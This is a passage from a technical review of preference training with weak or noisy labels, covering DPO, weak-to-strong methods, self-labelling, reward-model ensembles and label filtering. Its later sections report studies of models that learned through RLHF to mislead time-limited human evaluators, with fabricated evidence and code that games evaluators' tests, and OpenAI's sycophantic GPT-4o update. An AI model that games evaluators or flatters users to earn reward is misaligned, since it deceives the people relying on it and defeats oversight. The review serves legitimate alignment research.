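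The theorem explains the direction of the improvement better than its size. In this example, with unrelated errors, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to 57%, below both teachers. The six-point gain in the Tülu experiment must therefore depend on something the linear model leaves out, perhaps abilities that the Tülu model already had but SFT had not brought out.

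### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Ye and colleagues' starting policies had learned from a smaller model's mistakes, while the Tülu starting model had learned from strong demonstrations, including some by people and GPT-4o. The Tülu model needed less correction, so keeping it close to its starting point did less harm.

In Ye and colleagues' DPO runs, both responses in a pair came from the same policy, so the labeller had to distinguish between answers of similar quality. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from two models, one known to be stronger than the other. Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, the benefit grew with the average difference in quality, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale.

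Ordering each pair by model size matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time, so size was a fairly dependable guide. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. Ye and colleagues used a small model to judge content that it often couldn't assess. When they used an answer key instead, DPO helped even from a poor starting model, which suggests that this limitation matters a great deal. No experiment has varied all three factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

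If the only comparisons available are poor judgements of a poor policy's own answers, the evidence favours repairing the demonstrations. DPO looks more promising if the developer can produce pairs with a known difference in quality and starts from a sound model.

### When model size is a poor label

Some pairs did harm even in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Training the Tülu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. They suspect that DPO made the model less likely to give good answers, since both answers in each pair were much better than its own.

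Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a more general problem. If one model writes every preferred answer, its habits of style predict the label. For a feature that appears in a share $p_c$ of preferred answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, a classifier that sees only that feature is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

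If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models would not change this.

When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on its original preference data, which came from many models and a language-model judge, its average score rose by 4.8 percentage points. With pairs from only two models, the average change was −0.14 points. Adding more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the policies they tested. Geng and colleagues had earlier trained a larger OLMo model on pairs from two models and matched the results of its original data, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0. It is unclear why the method worked on the larger model but not on the smaller one.

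Size is also a less reliable guide on some tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, a 2026 study of combining such pairs, compared size-based labels with correct answers. The labels agreed with the correct answers on 84.5–89.1% of pairs from tasks in which models act as agents, but on about 66% of reasoning pairs. These figures cover only the minority of pairs that could be judged using the correct answers. In most of the others, both answers were wrong. One pair of search models lowered the student's score by 1.3 points.

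Preference pairs can still improve a model on reasoning tasks when their order is unreliable. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's maths solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's. This worked about as well as DPO with checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the 8-billion-parameter model worse.

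Lee and colleagues also paired solutions from a single model and ordered them by whether the final answers were correct. Preferring correct solutions raised maths accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but even preferring incorrect ones brought a gain. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO training itself, whatever the order of the pairs.

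### Weighting labels by confidence

A developer with some human labels can train a small model on them and have it label the rest. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, did this with 30% of the human labels in three datasets. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimisation, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$2\big(\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 0.5\big)$$

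where the score gap is the small model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. A pair on which the small model is 60% sure gets a weight of 0.2, and one on which it is 90% sure gets 0.8.

The small models agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of pairs. The measure of success was how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the SFT model's. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this averaged 70.6% over four tests, compared with 65.1% for ordinary DPO on all the human labels. For a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 68.8%, compared with 66.4%.

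One explanation is that the small model averages out some of the mistakes in the human labels. Its confident labels could then have fewer mistakes than the human ones, even though it disagrees with people on a third of pairs. Training on only its most confident 30% of labels also worked well, but weighting did better, averaging 72.3% compared with 68.5%.

The comparison with human labels is somewhat uneven. Each policy began with SFT on the responses its own labels marked as preferred, so the starting models differed, and a worse one has more room to improve. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

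Weighting cannot correct a systematic error. In the worked example, a small model that had learned the labels would prefer B to A with 60% confidence. The low weight of 0.2 would make training favour B less strongly, but it would not reverse the preference. A mistake made with high confidence would keep most of its weight.

### Using a weak model's change as the reward

If developers train a weak model on preferences, the change in its log-probabilities can serve as a reward, just as it does in DPO. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use this reward to train a stronger model towards

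$$\pi^{\text{strong}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}(y)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The method adjusts the strong model until its change in log-probability, multiplied by γ, matches the weak model's. It needs example responses but no preference pairs. At γ = 1, the strong model changes as much as the weak one did, and smaller values of γ make it change more.

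Amplification also magnifies errors. Suppose a weak model has learned the worked example's labels at β = 1, and the strong model starts by giving A, the right answer, 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. At γ = 1, the strong model's share of right answers rises to 83%. At γ = 0.1, a value that Zhu and colleagues used for dialogue, it falls to 12%.

In the main test, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the change that DPO made in a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the larger model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. Running DPO directly on the larger model with the same preference data gave a win rate of 39.3%. But training on the change in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which DPO had not improved, raised the win rate to 45.0%, so part of the gain may not come from better preferences.

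*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports the opposite result for Zhu and colleagues' method, which lowered a newer 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over two chat benchmarks from 35.2 to 25.6. The two papers used different models and settings, and they don't resolve the disagreement.

The 2026 paper uses the same signal to write better training data. As the weak model generates a response, the program favours words that preference training made more likely. SFT on these responses raised the strong model's average to 48.0, compared with 35.9 for SFT on the weak model's ordinary responses. Further training with DPO, with the new responses marked as preferred over the strong model's own, raised the average to 52.7.

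*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward word by word to the strong model's own responses. Reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers had improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a competition test to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 56.7%. Training the larger model to imitate the smaller one lowered its score to about 50%, while rewarding it according to how reinforcement learning had changed the smaller model raised its score to 63.1%.

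The small model's reward came from checked answers, so this experiment shows that improvements can transfer, but doesn't test weak labels. The best KL penalty differed between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not always mean higher accuracy, so a developer would still need some trusted answers to choose the penalty.

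## What have complete runs from weak labels to a trained model shown?

Complete runs have had mixed results. Anthropic trained an assistant against a reward model fitted without human labels, and the assistant scored as well on average as one trained with human labels. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had begun to flatter users. Adding user ratings as a reward was probably part of the cause.

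### Labels that a model gives itself

A pretrained model can act as its own weak labeller. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. The idea is that labels reflecting one concept the model already knows, such as mathematical correctness, should be easy to predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

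$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \text{ without example } i\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being labelled true. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 50.

Suppose the examples are the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, plus the reverse of each. In the best-scoring set of labels, the first two claims are true and their reverses are false, because labeling either claim true makes the other's label easier to predict. Labeling the reverses true instead would be equally free of contradictions, but the model assigns those labels a lower probability because it has already learned something about what "harmless"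 means.

The number of possible labellings is far too large to check, so a program searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable, given the current set. The program may also revisit an earlier example.
3. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
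4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ falls as the search goes on.

With the published settings, the search has a 90% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 1 point at the first iteration and a 46% chance at the thousandth, so it can undo early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The third step matters because a contradiction lowers the score no more than a change of about 0.04 in log-probability does, which is too little to prevent many contradictions. Without any consistency rule, the search on chat preferences nearly always ended with the same label on every example.

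The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on different labels.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a factual question true? | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Which chat response is better? | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one person per pair) |
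| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

People judged the blog posts correctly only 60% of the time, so training on their judgements would have been a poor way to bring out what the model could do. The lead over human labels on chat responses is modest, at 2.5 points on 933 test pairs. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they checked for leaked labels by deleting the labels from the data files and rerunning the method. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model.

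### Equally accurate labels can differ in value

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested whether ICM did well only because the models tolerate wrong labels. They compared ICM's labels with a second set that had random errors and exactly the same accuracy. Models given ICM's labels as examples in their prompts did substantially better on every task tested. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

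This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that random errors average out while systematic ones do not. But a prompt holds too few examples (160 for chat preferences) for much averaging, and random errors make it harder to see what the examples have in common. The model learning from ICM's errors was also the one that made them, and repeating a mistake it would have made anyway probably does little extra harm. The advantage applies to classification, though, and ICM's errors may still form a pattern that a policy can exploit in the second stage.

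The method cannot find a preference that is unlikely under the pretrained model's prior. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. When the prompt asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. It shows that maximising coherence is equivalent to preferring labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines which descriptions are short. This works when the model's prior is close to the process that produces the true labels, and an arbitrary preference for sun poems is far from that prior.

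A more troubling failure is when the model finds a coherent but wrong pattern. In the worked example, labels that always prefer the plausible wrong answer, B, to the right one, A, could be as easy to predict from one another as correct labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy tasks, on data with a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Every prompting and probing method in the study performed worse on this data. Some also did worse when one answer was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. Combining several predictors helped only partly. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they used tidier datasets, and warns that failures could go unnoticed where nobody has correct labels.

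A few human labels can sometimes correct the pattern. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how different groups answer survey questions. For each group, a person supplied the correct answers to the questions the program was least confident about, and the search was run again with those answers fixed. Four human answers raised accuracy by up to 33 percentage points, with the largest gain for Nigeria. Coherence fell as accuracy rose, so the most coherent labels had not been the most accurate. The gains came from the three groups with the worst initial results, which would probably have recovered somewhat on a second run anyway. Most other groups did not change significantly.

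### A Claude assistant trained without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues then ran both stages with ICM on the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. They built 5,000 comparisons, each pairing two responses with the claim that the first was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the second. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it. After the model had labelled every pair, they split the pairs into groups. For each group, they trained a copy of the model on the other groups and had it relabel the one left out. They repeated this for several rounds. Where labels conflicted, they kept the most confident one and made the others consistent with it.

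The researchers fitted one reward model to the final labels and another to human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes, on a mixture of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where they suspect the human labels were especially good.

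The self-labelled reward model was right on 79% of the comparisons in RewardBench, and the reward model fitted to 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two hard sets of comparisons, covering chat and maths, most of the reward models tested did little better than guessing, but the one fitted to human labels was right 66% of the time. Yet the assistant trained without human labels improved about 2.5 times as fast as the one trained with them, on both ordinary and hard chat prompts. This fits the loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that larger gaps between the reward model's scores might explain the speed.

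The main weakness of the evidence is that the final judge was another Anthropic reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus. If the judge and the self-labelled reward model both gave high scores to the same faults, learning those faults would have raised the assistant's score. The result therefore shows only that an assistant trained on the model's own labels can score well on a strong production reward model. Human judgements of the chat responses, or tests with answer keys for maths and code, would be better evidence of true reward.

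Using a model's own judgement in this way doesn't always work. For example, the agents' EM Posterior method failed in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4. ICM lets the model use other labelled examples to judge each pair, which may help, but the two trials differed in too many ways to isolate the reason for their different results.

People still have to say what the labels should measure. The researchers suggest writing principles for the assistant, using ICM to label which response follows each principle better, and then checking that the model interprets the principles as intended.

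### Moral judgements without moral labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, where people disagree and labels are hard to collect, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on those labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

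Results varied by type of question. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. A pretrained model may represent commonsense judgements more clearly because ordinary text contains many of them.

The "correct" answers here are mostly crowd workers' judgements. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can reproduce common moral opinions without seeing labels, but not that its judgements are right. If the workers share a prejudice, a model that reproduces it is scored as correct.

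The researchers also tested whether the models would grant basic rights equally to people from 213 social groups. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. But the expected answer is always to affirm the right, which favors a method that makes related labels agree. This may account for part of ICM's improvement.

### Reward models fitted to easy problems

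Developers can sometimes avoid weak labels by collecting reliable labels only on easy problems and hoping that the reward model also works on hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on competition maths problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. They used solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems might generalise further than a model trained to solve them.

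They mainly used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. A step such as expanding a bracket can appear in both easy and hard problems, so what the model learns about valid steps in easy problems might carry over to hard ones.

The table gives the percentage of test problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved in the main set of runs. Training also used an answer key for easy problems, but the reward model was the only source of reward for hard ones.

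| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO on easy problems, answer key only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The overall score of 34.0% beat the previous best reinforcement learning result of 33.0%, which came from a model trained with answers at every level. But nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the best policies solved only three more hard problems than the SFT model. With DPO, adding hard questions to the training data hurt performance, and the policy solved 11 fewer hard problems than the SFT model. In other runs that began from a weaker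 SFT model, PPO with the reward model solved seven more.

Sun, Yu and colleagues also chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems. Measuring that accuracy requires answers that a developer in this position would not have.

The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of problems overall when the reward model was used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem. Taking the most common answer among 256 solutions gave at most 46.0% for models of that size trained on easy problems. The benefit was larger on hard problems. In coding, a reward model fitted to introductory problems chose one of 16 programs written by another 34-billion-parameter model for each problem. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the model's single most likely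 program.

On maths, the best selection method was weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Best-of-n did worse, and the researchers suspect overoptimisation. Voting helps in the worked example because the reference model gives A four times as often as B. A's total is about 0.88 points per draw and B's is 0.26, even though each B scores slightly higher. However, voting would pick B if the problem were hard enough to make B much more common than A.

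Later work has extended the approach and shown its limits. The failures in *Three Concrete Challenges* also affected methods that learn from easy tasks, because a misleading feature in easy examples can dominate on hard ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model fitted without even easy labels, using neither marked steps nor known final answers, was competitive with ones fitted to expert annotations. The model was useful both for checking solutions and as a reward for reinforcement learning, even though it did not always locate the faulty step exactly.

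### Labels from people who can be misled

A policy trained on human approval may learn to produce mistakes people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and then had people evaluate the models' answers under a time limit.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's judgements of such arguments. Another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with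 human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading tasks, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after PPO. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

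| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing. They spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO and tried more tests, so their poor performance wasn't simply due to less care.

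The initial and trained models both invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more convincing, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The initial model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people much less often.

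A later check of the code makes these results seem less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the policy was given only the start of each passage during PPO, and the reward models were given none of it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it.

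Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy that could fit it, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, compared with about 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. Truncation was less severe in the programming task, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

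The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges with no time to read them, and that shortening inputs is common in such training. Their first point has some merit, because weak labels come from labellers who cannot check the work. But it does not address the policy's own lack of information. A policy that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by being more persuasive. The experiment is good evidence of what happens in that situation, but it provides little evidence of how often the situation arises in ordinary RLHF.

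### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings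 probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A simple calculation shows how small changes in weighting could do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. Suppose also that the model starts out giving each equally often and that $\beta$ is 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, the share of candid answers is then:

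| Weight on user ratings | Candid answers |
|---|---|
| 25% | 92% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 35% | 38% |
| 40% | 12% |

Raising the weight from 25% to 30% might look harmless, but another increase of the same size would make flattery the more common response.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results and later called that decision wrong. The trial was a weak check for sycophancy because users' approval was also part of the reward, and people who enjoy flattery when they rate an answer will probably enjoy it in a trial too.

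In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given right after an answer cannot reflect whether the advice later turned out badly.

OpenAI's account is more realistic than any laboratory experiment, but it can't show how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published neither the weights nor a comparison with the ratings removed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

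### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues provide the theory that OpenAI's account lacks. For a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses that agree, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. Training to the optimum then changes the share of agreement by exactly

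$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose labellers prefer agreement in 52.5% of comparisons, a bias that a small survey might miss. The fitted reward model then scores agreement 0.1 points higher. If the reference model agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.05$. But if the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the share at $\beta = 0.1$ rises to 2.7%. The same bias therefore produces much less agreement in a model that already puts high probability on the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

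Weak optimisation favours the group of responses with the higher average score, but as optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores matter more and the direction can reverse. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine-tenths of the agreeing responses score −0.5 and the rest score 1. Agreement has the lower average score, so from an even split its share falls to 45% at $\beta = 1$, but it rises to 94% at $\beta = 0.2$, where optimisation is stronger. A short trial run could therefore show sycophancy falling even though longer training would increase it.

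To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues split prompts into two groups: those where a reward model gave agreement a higher average score than correction, and those where it gave correction the higher score. They measured these averages on responses from a different model. As they increased $n$ in best-of-n selection, agreement with false beliefs rose in the first group and fell in the second. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. The selection experiment is the stronger evidence for the mechanism because the direction of the change matched the score differences measured beforehand.

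Other biases grow in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the training data, and that models can end up writing longer responses than are typical of that data. It also cites work in which SFT on conversations with a warmer style, without any preference training, increased agreement with users' false beliefs by about 40% across five models. Fine-tuning on selected responses could therefore increase sycophancy even if the reward model selected them only for their warm tone.

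Better reward models have not removed these biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores could also depend on the order of the answers and on styles typical of particular language models.

### Which errors could the policy exploit?

GPT-4o could already produce flattery, which can please users on almost any topic. Ratings that favour flattery are among the easiest labelling errors for a policy to exploit, because the model could get more reward without learning a new skill. The user trial also rewarded flattery.

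In the question-answering experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the policy could raise its reward on most questions only by exploiting the reward model. With the full passages restored, it could raise its reward by answering correctly, and it did. An imperfect labeller may therefore do little harm when doing the task well is a practical way to get a high score. On the programming task, however, a program could get the full reward by passing two easy tests, so solving the rest of the problem would not have raised the policy's reward.

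The answer key in Sun, Yu and colleagues' experiments blocked this kind of shortcut on easy problems. On hard problems, a solution only had to score well with the reward model, whether or not it was valid. Accuracy fell when DPO included hard problems, which could be a sign of exploitation. But the drop could also come from instability in DPO, since it did not appear in PPO with the same kind of reward.

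The Claude run is the hardest to interpret. Its reward model was poor at hard comparisons, but if its errors there were close to random, the policy had no consistent errors to exploit. The lower scores on maths and code would then reflect a lack of useful guidance. On chat, the assistant scored higher than its counterpart, but if the judge and the reward model shared a preference, the score could have hidden exploitation of the reward model. Having people compare the two assistants' chat responses, with enough time to check them, could help show whether this happened.

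## What limits the damage between the two stages?

Developers can keep the policy close to the reference model, score doubtful responses more cautiously, filter the preference labels, or collect new ones. These measures work best against random label noise and errors on unfamiliar responses. If the labeller consistently prefers plausible wrong answers, these measures at best slow the damage, and developers need some labels from a more reliable source to detect it.

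### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit an error, but the best weight for the penalty, β, depends on errors that the developer cannot see. In the worked example, the best β is about 0.79. If the labeller preferred the right answer, A, to the plausible wrong one, B, 55% of the time instead of 40%, a much weaker penalty would be better. The average score rises as β falls in both cases, so the developer cannot tell them apart from scores alone. Early stopping has the same problem, because training should stop when the true reward peaks, and the developer cannot see that peak.

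Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the true reward lost to a reward model's errors grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β, so a penalty that is too weak can greatly increase the loss. A strong penalty can also prevent useful changes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference model wherever the reward model is reliably right. Ye and colleagues had this problem with DPO when policies that started with many mistakes needed to change more than a safe β allowed.

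Label noise can make a previously safe setting unsafe. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on a reward model fitted to the original labels and another on a reward model fitted after they flipped 30% of the labels at random. They used a public reward model as the true reward. The first policy's true reward kept rising, but the second's fell late in training, and the second policy also moved further from the reference model. If the noise had only shrunk the gaps between the reward model's scores, the second policy would have stayed closer to the reference model, so the noise probably also introduced new errors for the policy to exploit.

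Conservative training in one stage doesn't guarantee safety in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a reasoning model trained more conservatively on fixed data can exploit the reward model more when it later trains on its own outputs.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If several reward models disagree about a response, its score is doubtful. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five reward models to the same labels, varying only the random seed. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then reversed 25% of the labels.

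With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles trained on noisy labels reached a true reward up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. Without label errors, the improvement was up to about 30%. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

With PPO, the cautious ensemble rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final true reward. However, in the main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty by the final true reward it produced, which a developer with only weak labels couldn't do.

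Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the plausible scores for a response, such as those from an ensemble. If two reward models give a response 3 points and 1 point, the combined score is 1.95 when β is 10, 1.57 when β is 1, and 1.07 when β is 0.1. As β shrinks, the combined score moves from near the mean toward the lowest score, so disagreement should lower the score more when the KL penalty is weaker. If the reward models all agree, the combined score equals their common score at every β.

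In the worked example, five reward models fitted to the same labels would all score B about 0.4 points above A, so B would lead by the same amount in their mean and lowest scores. Penalizing disagreement between the models would reverse the order only if they disagreed much more about B. Suppose their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 for B and 0.2 for A. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave B at 1.90 and A at 2.00. But if the models disagreed because B had few labels, collecting more labels from the same labeller would reduce the disagreement and put B ahead again.

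Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in reward models fitted to real data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and built five reward models on each. All 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two reward models built on different pretrained models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reward models built on the same pretrained model agreed more often, and scored each other's top responses too highly.

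Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better, though they take a lot of compute to build. Policies still exploited errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. These results are consistent with the theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, in which averaging more reward models recovers the result of training on the true reward if their errors are unbiased, but does not remove shared errors.

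Taking the lowest score from several reward models also requires the models to share a zero point, which preference labels don't supply. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

Developers can also make a single reward model cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n selection by estimating how unusual a response is and subtracting a multiple of that estimate from its score. This should help with unusual responses that score too high. But B makes up 10% of the reference model's output, so the penalty would probably lower its score only slightly, and it could greatly lower the score of a right answer that the model rarely finds.

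### Filtering out wrong labels

Another approach is to discard labels that look wrong while fitting the reward model. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side. For each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels contradict its scores least, and the other model trains on them. The remaining 20–30% of the batch is left out. Both models train on easy pairs before hard ones, which helps them improve at a similar rate.

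Using two models helps because a model that filters its own data tends to keep labels that match its mistakes. With 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped at random, the paired method reached 74% accuracy on RewardBench. The same training order without filtering reached 72%, and a single model that filtered its own data reached 68%.

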